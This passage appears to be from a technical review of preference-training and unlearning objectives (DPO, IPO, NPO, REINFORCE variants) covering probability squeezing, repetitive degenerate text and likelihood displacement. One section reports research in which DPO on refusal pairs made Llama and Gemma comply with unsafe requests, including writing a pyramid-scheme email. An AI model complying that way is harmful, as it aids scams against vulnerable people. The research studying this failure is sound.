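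To find where the probability went, Ren built a sequence from the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. The sequence may not be readable, because each token is predicted from the dataset's text and not from the earlier tokens in the sequence. Its probability rose steadily during DPO, and also rose when the context was a random string, which shows that the model's predictions were becoming more sharply peaked in general.

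All of this happened with the built-in weight in place. The weight scales the squeezing on each pair according to the margin, but squeezing is worst for responses that are already unlikely, and a pair with such a response can still have a small margin. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, finds the effect in "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model would hardly ever produce. DPO's weight is often too weak to suppress the gradient on these pairs, and the push against the dispreferred response stays disproportionately large and noisy.

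#### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If unlikely dispreferred responses cause the problem, making them more likely before DPO should help. Ren fine-tuned one model on both responses in each pair and another on only the preferred responses, which is the usual practice. Ren then trained both models with DPO in the same way and used ChatGPT and Claude 3 to compare the two models' answers.

| Epochs of DPO | Wins for fine-tuning on both, judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude 3 |
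|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, the model that had also learned from bad answers was slightly worse, so the additional text alone did not help. It became the better model only once DPO began to lower the probability of those answers. At the same time, most other responses lost probability more slowly than in the usual procedure, and the probability of the most-likely-token sequence dropped sharply at the start of DPO. This pattern fits the squeezing explanation well. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the two judges differ by up to 14 points.

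The remedy only partly fixes repetition. Ren checked answers to held-out prompts and reports that both models still produced degenerate responses. He says the new procedure reduced the problem "to some extent" but gives no count. Two of the printed examples come from DPO models whose training included the weight. One repeats variations on "thank you for using me", and the other repeats "What if it makes you" over and over.

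### From peaked predictions to repeated words

A model could be nearly certain of every next word and still write a good sentence, so a peaked distribution does not by itself make text repetitive. The connection between peaked distributions and repetition is easiest to see in a model like Ren's, which looks only at the previous token. If one continuation dominates after each token, the starting token determines the rest of the output. With 16 tokens in the vocabulary, some token must recur within 17 tokens, and from there the text repeats forever. If the most likely token after "when" is "when", the model repeats that single word.

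Real language models condition on the whole context, so they need not loop in this way. But their most likely continuations are already repetitive. In the experiments of Welleck and colleagues, an ordinary model's most likely next token had already appeared in the previous 128 tokens 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token in human text. The 44% repetition rate above also came from choosing the most likely token at every step.

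Random sampling normally protects a model from this because it often picks a token other than the most likely one. But once squeezing gives the most likely token 98% or 99% of the probability at each step, sampling produces almost the same text as always choosing it, which would account for the loops in the DPO paper's failed summaries. Each repetition can also make the next one more likely, because the context then contains more copies of the same word.

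The account predicts that a model will collapse onto words it already favoured. That seems plausible for "when", which often begins summaries of personal stories, but it does not explain collapse onto rare tokens. Later experiments trace that kind of collapse to a shift in the model's hidden states.

### What the weight cannot restrain

So far, the weight seems useful for limiting a process that could otherwise continue unchecked. But there are theoretical reasons to think it limits the process least on the kind of data developers use.

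#### Preferences without disagreement

Suppose that many people compare the same two responses and a share q of them prefer the first. Averaged over their votes, DPO moves the margin in proportion to q − σ(beta × m). The movement stops when σ(beta × m) equals q, at a margin of

m = log(q / (1 − q)) / beta

With beta at 0.1, the margin settles at about 14 nats when 80% of votes favor the first response, and at about 46 when 99% do. The weight slows the margin's growth and eventually stops it, because as the margin grows, votes for the first response lose weight and votes for the second gain it until the two balance. Without the weight, the average push stays at 2q − 1, where q is the share of votes for the first response, however large the margin gets, so even a 51% preference drives the margin to infinity.

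But when q is 1, the resting point under DPO is infinite too. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) centred their criticism of DPO on this in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can represent that only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero whatever the value of beta, so the penalty that beta is meant to control no longer keeps the policy close to the reference model.

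People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of their votes is often unanimous. If 80% of people would prefer the first of two responses, there is a 51% chance that three randomly chosen voters all choose it. It is common to collect only one vote per pair, and then the sample is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore expect overfitting to be a substantial problem for language models, where the same two responses almost never come up twice.

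Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from the same Bradley-Terry model as DPO, but it is thought to be more robust in practice. Its separate reward model never fits the preference data perfectly, so the rewards stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

Their alternative, IPO, trains the margin towards a fixed target of 1/(2 × tau), where tau is its version of beta. With tau at 0.1, the target is 5 nats, even if the preference is unanimous. They tried both methods on small simulated problems with a handful of options, and DPO could overfit where IPO did not, as *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) recounts. However, *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target must be large enough to overcome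 the reference model's initial errors. If the reference model favours the wrong response by 30 nats, a gain of 5 nats still leaves the trained model favouring it by 25.

The argument is sound for a single pair, but it probably overstates the problem for a whole dataset. A language model uses the same parameters for every pair, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can have the same effect as conflicting labels on one pair. If a fifth of the annotators prefer long answers and the rest prefer short ones, changing how strongly the model favours short answers cannot fit all their labels. Only a model that can memorise each pair separately can fit them all, and large models trained for several epochs may come close.

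#### A worked case of repetition

An infinite margin need not mean repetition, since the preferred response could take all the probability, but *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* shows that the DPO loss does not require this. The result assumes that no response is both preferred in one pair and dispreferred in another, and that the model can set each response's probability freely. The loss then reaches its minimum whenever all the dispreferred responses have zero probability and the preferred ones have any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text that appears nowhere in the data. A larger beta slows the approach to such a solution but cannot change where training ends up.

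This describes where the minima are, but training might still find a good one. In the bag-of-words model, it does not. Each word has one score, and training on a single pair changes the scores by a multiple, s, of the difference in word counts. DPO's weight affects the scores only through s, which is the sum of all the steps so far, each multiplied by the weight at the time.

In the earlier example, the preferred text is "lost my dog today" and the dispreferred one is "dog dog was lost". "My" and "today" each have a count difference of +1, "dog" and "was" each have −1, and "lost" has 0. Suppose these five words are the whole vocabulary and start out equally likely. The margin then equals 4 × s, so s is 5 when the margin reaches 20 nats. The table shows the result at that point.

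| Text | Probability at the start | At a margin of 20 nats |
|---|---|---|
| lost my dog today | 0.0016 | 0.00000002 |
| my my my my | 0.0016 | 0.06 |
| All texts made only of "my" and "today" | 0.026 | 0.99 |

The preferred text has become about 85,000 times less likely, while the DPO loss with beta at 0.1 has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13. The formula for margin growth holds exactly in this model. DPO takes about twice as long to reach a margin of 20 nats as a run with its weight fixed at one half, but both end at exactly the same probabilities.

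In this model, the preferred text always becomes less probable relative to such repetition, unless it consists only of words with the largest count difference. This happens fastest when the two responses are similar, because a few words then account for the entire difference. A run stopped early enough to protect the similar pairs may therefore not have learned much from the others.

### From simple models to real training

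These mathematical models describe directions and rates of change. They cannot predict how many training steps a real language model can take before its text breaks down, or whether it will break down at all in a run of normal length.

The same researchers trained DPO models on summaries for 10,000 steps with a batch size of 16, or about five passes over 30,000 pairs. Despite the degenerate solutions that their theory allows, the DPO models scored better than the fine-tuned models they started from. On a dialogue task, DPO won 64.2% of comparisons with its starting model, and the best of the researchers' own methods won 65.8%. They used a validation set to choose both the stopping point and beta, so the results show that DPO can stay far from collapse with those checks, but provide little evidence about what happens if training continues without them.

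The growth formula assumes plain gradient descent, but Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the weights of all pairs shrink together, that average shrinks too, and the division offsets much of the shrinkage. In the one-variable model, the margin would then keep growing at a fairly steady rate even with DPO's weight, until the gradients became too small for the optimiser to rescale. The weight still matters if some pairs remain hard, because their large gradients keep the average high while the gradients of the easy pairs shrink. Under RMSprop, the weight therefore works mainly by favouring some pairs over others, and the factors of 15 and 1,100 probably exaggerate how much it slows training overall.

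Finally, the simple models leave out most of the network. The bag-of-words model has no context, and Ren's analysis treats the features that the last layer uses for its predictions as fixed. In a real model, those features change with every training step and are shared across all prompts, so pushing down one response can alter predictions for unrelated prompts.

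## Experiments that switch the weight on and off

The most direct way to test whether the weight prevents degenerate text is to train the same model twice, changing only the weight. The cleanest such tests come from machine unlearning, in which developers try to make a trained model forget particular texts, such as private data or copyrighted books, without retraining it from scratch.

### Gradient ascent and its weighted version

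The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training. It lowers log p(y) for every text y that the model should forget, always with the same weight. This is the unweighted objective without the term for the preferred response.

*Negative Preference Optimization* derives a weighted counterpart, NPO, by deleting the preferred response from the DPO loss. With r for the ratio p(y) / p_ref(y), the loss for one text is

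NPO loss = (2 / beta) × log(1 + r^beta)

Differentiating with respect to log p(y) gives the weight on each text:

weight = 2 × r^beta / (1 + r^beta)

NPO's gradient is this weight times ∇log p(y), and gradient ascent's is the same with the weight fixed at one. Since r equals one at the start, both methods begin with the same step. The NPO weight then falls towards zero as the text becomes less likely. It is twice DPO's built-in weight for a pair whose preferred response is as likely as it was at the start.

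| Fall in log p(y), in nats | Gradient ascent | NPO with beta 0.01 | NPO with beta 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.00009 |

As in DPO, changing beta moves the method between its weighted and unweighted forms. As beta approaches zero, r^beta approaches one for any fixed r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Beta's effect is easier to isolate in NPO than in DPO because the NPO loss is divided by beta. The first step is therefore the same at every setting, and beta controls only how soon the weight fades.

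The researchers prove how much this matters for logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of parameters. They assume that there are no more examples to forget than parameters and that the examples barely overlap. Under gradient ascent, the model's score for each example then drifts in proportion to the number of steps, t. Under NPO, it drifts by roughly log(1 + c × t) / beta, where c depends on the learning rate and the data, so NPO needs exponentially more steps to move as far. The theorem concerns only the distance travelled, so it doesn't show how far a language model can move before it stops writing sentences.

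#### The dial in a small classifier

To test the adjustable weight, the researchers trained a small classifier on 1,200 artificial examples and then tried to make it forget 200 of them. They compared the result with a classifier trained from scratch on the other 1,000. They measured the divergence between the two models' predictions on the forgotten examples and on the retained ones, both of which a perfect method would bring to zero.

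Gradient ascent came close on the forgotten examples, but its predictions on the retained ones kept getting worse. Adding a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the examples to be kept, did not stop this. With NPO plus a retain loss, the error on the retained examples rose slowly and then levelled off. The researchers had chosen learning rates that kept gradient ascent stable over the 2,000 steps, so they did not put it at a disadvantage.

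Lowering beta in stages moved NPO's path between the two errors closer to that of gradient ascent, as the formula predicts. This is good evidence that the fading of the weight causes the difference, since nothing else about the objective changed. But the test used a classifier with two possible answers, which cannot repeat itself, so nothing in the test corresponds to degenerate text.

### Forgetting fictitious authors

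The same researchers then tested language models on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers written by GPT-4. They trained a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters on all 200, then trained it to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Model utility measures how much of its general abilities and knowledge the model keeps. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between this model and one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. The researchers count any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

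With gradient ascent, utility soon dropped to zero. Forget quality improved briefly and then fell too, because a model that writes gibberish doesn't resemble one that was never trained on data about the authors. On the 1% task, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step. The divergence from the original model grew extremely fast, and the researchers describe the output of gradient-ascent methods as repeated words or gibberish. This is the same kind of failure as the DPO paper's "when" summaries, in a different model and on a different task.

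NPO remained far more stable. On the 5% task, only NPO and its variants achieved meaningful forget quality. On the 10% task, only NPO with a retain loss did so while preserving most of the model's utility. When asked about a forgotten author, that model wrote fluent sentences in the usual form but with the wrong facts.

The gap widened on larger tasks. NPO with a retain loss was the only method to pass the test when forgetting 20% or 30% of the authors. At 50% its forget quality fell to about 0.001, but multiplying the retain loss by five brought forget quality back above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. With a multiplier of twelve, the method also passed at 90%. Weighting the examples was therefore not enough on the hardest tasks, where the model also needed a larger retain loss.

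Like the DPO paper's baseline, plain gradient ascent lacks both the weight and the reference model, since the reference enters NPO only through the weight. Another baseline, which comes closer to separating their effects, combined gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model on the authors to be kept. It never reached meaningful forget quality on the 5% and 10% tasks, so this kind of penalty did not replace the weight. A stronger penalty, or one that also covered the forgotten authors, might have done better.

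The later NPO steps probably did shrink, although AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, rescales gradients much as RMSprop does and could in principle have cancelled the fading. AdamW's running average of gradient sizes usually spans about a thousand steps, and the tasks up to 10% took roughly 12 to 125 steps, so the large early gradients stayed in the average throughout.

### Fading without a reference model

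A later method makes it possible to separate fading from anchoring. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, trace the damage done by gradient ascent to the identity

∇log p = (1 / p) × ∇p

When a token's probability p is 0.001, the factor 1/p multiplies the gradient of p by a thousand, so gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of tokens the model has already forgotten. The proposed remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by p^alpha, where alpha is unrelated to the constant in the DPO paper's baseline. Setting alpha to zero gives plain gradient ascent, and setting it to one cancels the factor 1/p. With alpha at one, the force on log p is p, which for unlikely tokens is almost the same as the force of the 2019 unlikelihood penalty, p / (1 − p).

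The weight depends only on the current model, with no reference model or margin, yet it protected the rest of the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly each training step pushed Llama 2 towards a higher loss on the text to be kept, while the model forgot 5% of the TOFU authors over about 60 steps. With plain gradient ascent, this harm was about as large as the intended effect on the forgotten authors, and most of it came between steps 20 and 40. With the weight, the harm was much smaller than the intended effect.

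They compare the weight to early stopping and find that even plain gradient ascent could do more good than harm if it did not go too far. This fits the suspicion that the length of the unreported baseline run in the DPO paper mattered a great deal.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) cites experiments in which weighting individual tokens worked better than NPO's weighting of whole texts. It also reports that methods based on gradient ascent or NPO still produce "spurious unlearning", in which the model only appears to have forgotten.

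#### A comparison on another kind of model

*Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on the 10% task, using LLaDA with eight billion parameters and Dream with seven billion. Both models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, instead of writing from left to right. The scores below measure overlap with the correct answers, so a good method has a low score on forgotten authors and high scores elsewhere.

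| Method | LLaDA: forgotten authors | LLaDA: kept authors | LLaDA: world facts | Dream: forgotten authors | Dream: kept authors | Dream: world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient difference | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
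| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Gradient difference usually means gradient ascent with a retain loss. Lee and colleagues write that they added the same retain loss to every method, which would make the second and third rows the same method. The two rows have different scores, so the third is the safer one to compare with NPO and weighted gradient ascent.

In that comparison, the weight helped, but less than in the earlier TOFU experiments. Both weighted methods forgot more than gradient difference did. On LLaDA they also kept slightly more about the other authors, but on Dream, NPO kept slightly less. Without a weight, Dream lost some world facts even with the retain loss. LLaDA lost none even under plain gradient ascent, so training without a weight does not ruin every model within a given number of steps.

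#### NPO can fail too

The weight alone does not keep NPO from damaging the model. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) ran NPO without a retain loss on the 5% task for ten epochs, and model utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11. They suspected that NPO was also erasing ordinary words such as "the". They had ChatGPT pick out the words that carried the unwanted facts and trained only against those, but utility still fell by 74%.

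Zhou and colleagues point out that, under the softmax, a token's probability can fall because other tokens' logits rise, which is the mechanism behind squeezing. A weight that depends only on the unwanted text cannot control which other tokens gain probability. Their method lowers the unwanted tokens' logits directly and trains the model to keep the remaining words. It preserved far more utility at a similar level of forgetting.

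### Reinforcement learning on stored answers

Reinforcement learning experiments include something like the preferred response that unlearning leaves out, because they train on both good and bad answers to the same prompts. In REINFORCE, the basic method, a model generates answers, each answer gets a score, and training raises or lowers the answer's log-probability in proportion to that score. If right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, and training reuses a stored set of answers, the loss is linear in the log-probabilities, like the unweighted preference loss.

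In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) tested this with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 7,473 training problems, and about a third were wrong. They then trained the model on the stored answers for one epoch, with no penalty for drifting from the original model.

Plain REINFORCE first improved accuracy and then collapsed. By the end, most of its solutions to test problems were degenerate and did not even contain "The answer is", the phrase that introduces the result. Their own method, TOPR, multiplies the push against each wrong answer by

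weight = min(1, p(y) / p_start(y))

where p_start is the probability under the model that generated the data. Right answers keep a weight of one. With this change, accuracy kept rising and fewer answers were invalid than before training.

This experiment is probably the closest match to the original claim about DPO. Good and bad answers to the same prompts came from the same model, the stored data did not change, and the two runs differed only in the weight on the wrong answers. The weight fades much faster than DPO's, since a fall of 10 nats reduces it to about 0.00005. It also depends on the fall relative to the starting model, so the experiment does not separate the effect of fading from that of anchoring.

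Le Roux and colleagues also trained a model with DPO on pairs made from these answers. The model did not collapse and performed well, although TOPR did much better. Training only on the right answers was also stable, but gave much lower accuracy than TOPR. Learning from the wrong answers evidently helped, provided that the push against them weakened during training.

#### Stability from a small constant shift

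A second set of experiments prevented collapse without any fading. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a baseline from every score. If the baseline equals the average score for a prompt, the total upward push equals the total downward push. A lower baseline strengthens the push towards right answers and weakens the push against wrong ones. For example, when half the answers are right, setting the baseline 0.1 below the average raises the upward push from 1 to 1.1 and reduces the downward push from 1 to 0.9.

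The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, and replaced the stored answers every 250 steps. All seven runs collapsed with the baseline at the average, but training remained stable when the baseline was 0.1 lower. Raising the baseline above the average made training collapse sooner.

Their theory predicts a threshold where the baseline equals the average reward. In a model that can set each response's probability freely, training with a baseline below the average leaves a distribution that still covers many responses. Once the baseline reaches the average, the distribution usually shrinks to a single response. In a simulation with 100 options and an average reward of about 0.54, this change was abrupt.

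The unweighted preference objective is at the threshold, since each pair pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down with equal weight. If a model could set every probability freely, training would move all the probability to the preferred response, which would do no harm. But a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and Arnal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the resulting loss of diversity.

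If the same holds for pairs, the constant in the DPO paper's baseline matters more than it first appears. Setting it to about 0.8 corresponds to forces of 1.1 and 0.9. A run at 0.8 might have stayed coherent for much longer than one at 1, although neither has a weight that fades.

Lowering the baseline is equivalent to adding a little ordinary training on every stored answer, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes the added term as imitation of an older version of the model, and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) treats it as a regulariser that keeps the model near the stored data. The stable runs are therefore evidence that such a term can replace a fading weight, at least for about 2,000 steps when fresh data is added regularly.

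Le Roux and colleagues are more pessimistic about this remedy. They argue that a shift guarantees stability in general only if it is large enough to cancel every negative score, because the loss otherwise has no lower bound, and that with a shift this large the model learns nothing from its mistakes. But in the freely adjustable model of Arnal and colleagues, the probabilities settle even though the loss has no lower bound. So an unbounded loss is a warning sign but does not by itself imply collapse.

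#### Why fresh answers are safer

Negative scores are much less dangerous when the model trains on answers that it has just written. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles in both ways. With a fixed set of stored answers, training was stable only if no score was negative. With fresh answers, a mixture of positive and negative scores was the most stable choice. (They had deliberately made the copy of the model that wrote the fresh answers slightly different from the one in training, and this mismatch made purely positive scores the least stable.)

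They favour the explanation that a model seldom generates text to which it assigns a low probability. A wrong answer that has become a thousand times less likely is generated a thousand times less often, so the average push against it fades without an added weight. Stored answers, including those in most preference pairs, are reused in every epoch however unlikely they have become, so the push against them does not fade in this way.

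### An apparent counterexample

A 2025 student project at Stanford trained a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. A reward model scored the trained model's answers above the starting model's 87.9% of the time after "unlikelihood" training on 8,000 pairs, compared with about 75% after DPO on 60,000.

This need not contradict the DPO paper, in which the baseline called Unlikelihood wrote nonsense, because the training differed in three ways. The project used the 2019 penalty, which weakens as the text becomes unlikely. It added this penalty to the complete DPO loss, which kept the built-in weight. It also penalised the starting model's own most likely answer to the prompt, which the model would otherwise often have produced, whereas the dispreferred responses in the dataset came from other models.

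A variant in the same project minimised log p directly, as the DPO paper's baseline does, and reached 89.3% on the full data. But it scaled this penalty by how badly the model ranked the pair, and in most versions the penalty fell to zero once the model ranked the pair correctly. The project shows that penalising a model's own likely mistakes can help, but no run tested a penalty whose weight never shrinks.

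### From unwanted text to preference pairs

Unlearning is in some ways a harsher test than preference training. Gradient ascent makes a text less likely without specifying what should become more likely, while a preference pair includes a response that should gain probability. In the TOFU experiments, a version of DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer typically failed by giving that answer even to common-sense questions, not by producing gibberish. The TOFU runs also used a learning rate ten times that of the DPO paper and repeated a small set of texts for ten epochs. Gradient ascent's collapse within a few dozen steps therefore does not show how soon unweighted preference training would fail.

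The REINFORCE results apply better to preference training, because the unweighted runs failed even with right answers to the same prompts. The experiments still differ because the scores came from checking a final answer, and a prompt could have many more right answers than wrong ones or the reverse. For preference pairs, the direct comparison between a linear and a logistic loss is still the handwritten-digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, which produced no text.

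The unlearning experiments probably also overstate how much DPO's weight protects the model. The weights in NPO and TOPR shrink whenever the unwanted text becomes less likely, but DPO's weight depends only on the margin between the two responses. With beta at 0.1, if both responses in a pair lose 40 nats of log-probability, NPO's weight on the dispreferred response drops to about 4% of its initial value, while DPO's weight stays at one half.

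## Falling probabilities under DPO's own weight, and the fixes tested

DPO's built-in weight does not prevent likelihood displacement, in which the preferred responses lose probability while the loss improves. In some affected runs, the model only worded its answers differently, but in others it began to comply with dangerous requests that it used to refuse.

### The unweighted loss inside the DPO loss

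The reason lies in the loss itself, as Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, show by splitting it into two parts. For a single pair, with z for beta × m, the split takes one line:

log(1 + exp(−z)) = −z/2 + log(exp(z/2) + exp(−z/2))

The first part, −z/2, is the unweighted loss multiplied by beta/2. The second part is smallest when the margin is zero and grows equally in both directions, whichever response the label favours. Its slope is zero at the start of training and approaches one half as the margin grows, so at large margins it almost cancels the first part's constant slope of −1/2. The size of the combined slope is the built-in weight.

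DPO is therefore unweighted training that slows as the margin grows. The loss does not fix the level of the two log-probabilities, a gap that Guo and colleagues call likelihood underdetermination. Once the margin is large, nothing in the loss pushes either probability back up. After fine-tuning, both responses are far more likely than meaningless text, so their probabilities can fall a long way.

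This explains why the probabilities can fall, but not why they do. The loss would equally allow both to rise.

### How one update can lower both responses

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives how a single update affects each response. Here g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities.

1. One step of gradient descent on a pair moves the parameters by C × (g_w − g_l), where C is the learning rate times beta times the built-in weight.
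2. For a small step, a log-probability changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement.
3. The two changes are therefore

change in log p(y_w) ≈ C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

change in log p(y_l) ≈ C × (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

The dot product g_w · g_l measures how closely the two gradients align. It appears in both lines, so each response's gradient also changes the probability of the other response. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. Three outcomes are possible.

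| Size of g_w · g_l | Preferred response | Dispreferred response |
|---|---|---|
| Below both ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² | Rises | Falls |
| Between ‖g_w‖² and a larger ‖g_l‖² | Falls | Falls further |
| Between ‖g_l‖² and a larger ‖g_w‖² | Rises further | Rises |

Suppose ‖g_w‖² is 4, ‖g_l‖² is 9 and the dot product is 5. With C at 1, the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 nat and that of the dispreferred response falls by 4. The margin grows by 3 nats, so the loss decreases.

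The built-in weight appears only in C, which is always positive, so it can't turn a fall in probability into a rise. When an update combines many pairs, the weights affect its direction because they set how much each pair contributes.

Yuan and colleagues report that the dispreferred response often has the larger gradient, so the probabilities of both responses usually fall together. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on pairs of Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both summaries on held-out data. SimPO and IPO, which weight pairs differently, also lowered both log-probabilities when measured per token.

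#### The role of shared words

The gradients overlap most where the two responses contain the same words. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with answers in several styles. In one style, the preferred and dispreferred answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative". In others, both answers added the same words after the label, as in "Positive sentiment" or "Positive sentiment based on my judgement".

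The preferred answer became more likely only in the single-word version. With a shared ending it became less likely, and the longer ending lowered its probability more. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposite directions, while those for the shared words were much more alike, sometimes almost identical.

The theory correctly predicts the order of these results but not their size. In the versions with shared endings, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the preferred answer's probability to rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the approximation in step 2, which holds only for small gradient steps, is too loose. The condition is therefore better for explaining displacement than for predicting exactly when it starts.

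### Answers of a single word

Shared words cannot be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with one-token answers. They used prompts that ask whether a model would make a certain statement. After brief fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt for 100 steps, with beta at 0.1, and repeated this with up to ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability |
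|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 |

The sharpest fall in probability was harmless. When Llama was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", nearly all the probability "Yes" lost went to other spellings of the same answer, such as lowercase "yes", so its answer still agreed with the statement.

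The table shows the largest fall between any two steps of a run, so the probability may recover later. In the "Sure" over "Yes" runs, tokens such as "No", "Never" and "Perhaps" were among those whose probability had risen most after five steps, each in one run out of five. By the end, the probability of "Sure" was on average 0.86 higher than before DPO.

The rise of "Yes" in a model trained to say "No" was also brief. In OLMo, the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average within five steps, but by step 25 most of the probability had moved to variants of "no". Stopping after a few steps would have taught the model the opposite of the preferred answer.

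#### Why the opposite answer can gain

These results differ from the three-token calculation for the squeezing effect, where pushing one token up and another down at the same position worked as intended, because that calculation changed the logits directly. Both Razin and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues prove that the preferred token's probability also rises when training adjusts only the last layer. It can fall when training also changes the model's internal features.

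A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, W_z, and its logit is the dot product W_z · h. To widen the gap between the preferred and dispreferred tokens, training moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. The logit of every token in the vocabulary then changes in proportion to

W_z · (W_w − W_l)

A third token gains if its numbers line up with this difference. Suppose the only tokens are "Yes", "No" and "Never", with two numbers each. The first number runs from negative to positive, and the second from emphatic to neutral. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 1), which means less negative and more neutral. "Yes" is even less negative than "No", so it gains the most.

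| Token | Numbers | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats, as the loss requires, but the model now outputs "Yes". Real training also changes the tokens' numbers, which this example holds fixed. In all six combinations that Razin and colleagues measured, most of the difference between the two tokens lay outside the preferred token's direction, so unrelated or opposite tokens can gain probability.

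### Refusals that turned into compliance

The same researchers found a more serious case in safety training. They took two chat models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, that already refused most requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of about 450 unsafe prompts. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals.

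One pass of DPO over this data made the models less safe. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Before training, Llama twice refused to write an email luring retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

This took roughly a dozen updates, with only about 370 training prompts in batches of 32. Razin and colleagues chose the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, five times that of the DPO paper, so a lower rate might have done less damage. This kind of data is realistic, though, because developers often train a model on pairs of its own responses.

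IPO sets a fixed target for the margin, but it lowered the log-probabilities of the preferred responses even more than DPO did. Limiting the margin therefore does not stop those log-probabilities from falling.

#### Finding the pairs responsible

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose responses produce similar hidden states. Their measure is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the hidden states at every position of the preferred response to get H_w, and do the same for the dispreferred response to get H_l. Then

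CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with hidden states in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the probability of the preferred response will fall. Computing the score requires only one pass of the model over the data and no training.

To test the score, they sorted pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking and ran DPO on each group separately. The preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring group. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the falls. UltraFeedback pairs come from different models and probably seldom differ by just a word or two, so this need not contradict the GPT-2 results.

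The score partly measures length. Almost all hidden states in these models have a positive dot product with each other, so a long dispreferred response raises the score whatever its content. One of Gemma's highest-scoring pairs had 268 preferred and 564 dispreferred tokens, while one of Llama's lowest had 508 preferred and 16 dispreferred. The UltraFeedback test therefore doesn't show how much of the effect comes from similarity and how much from length.

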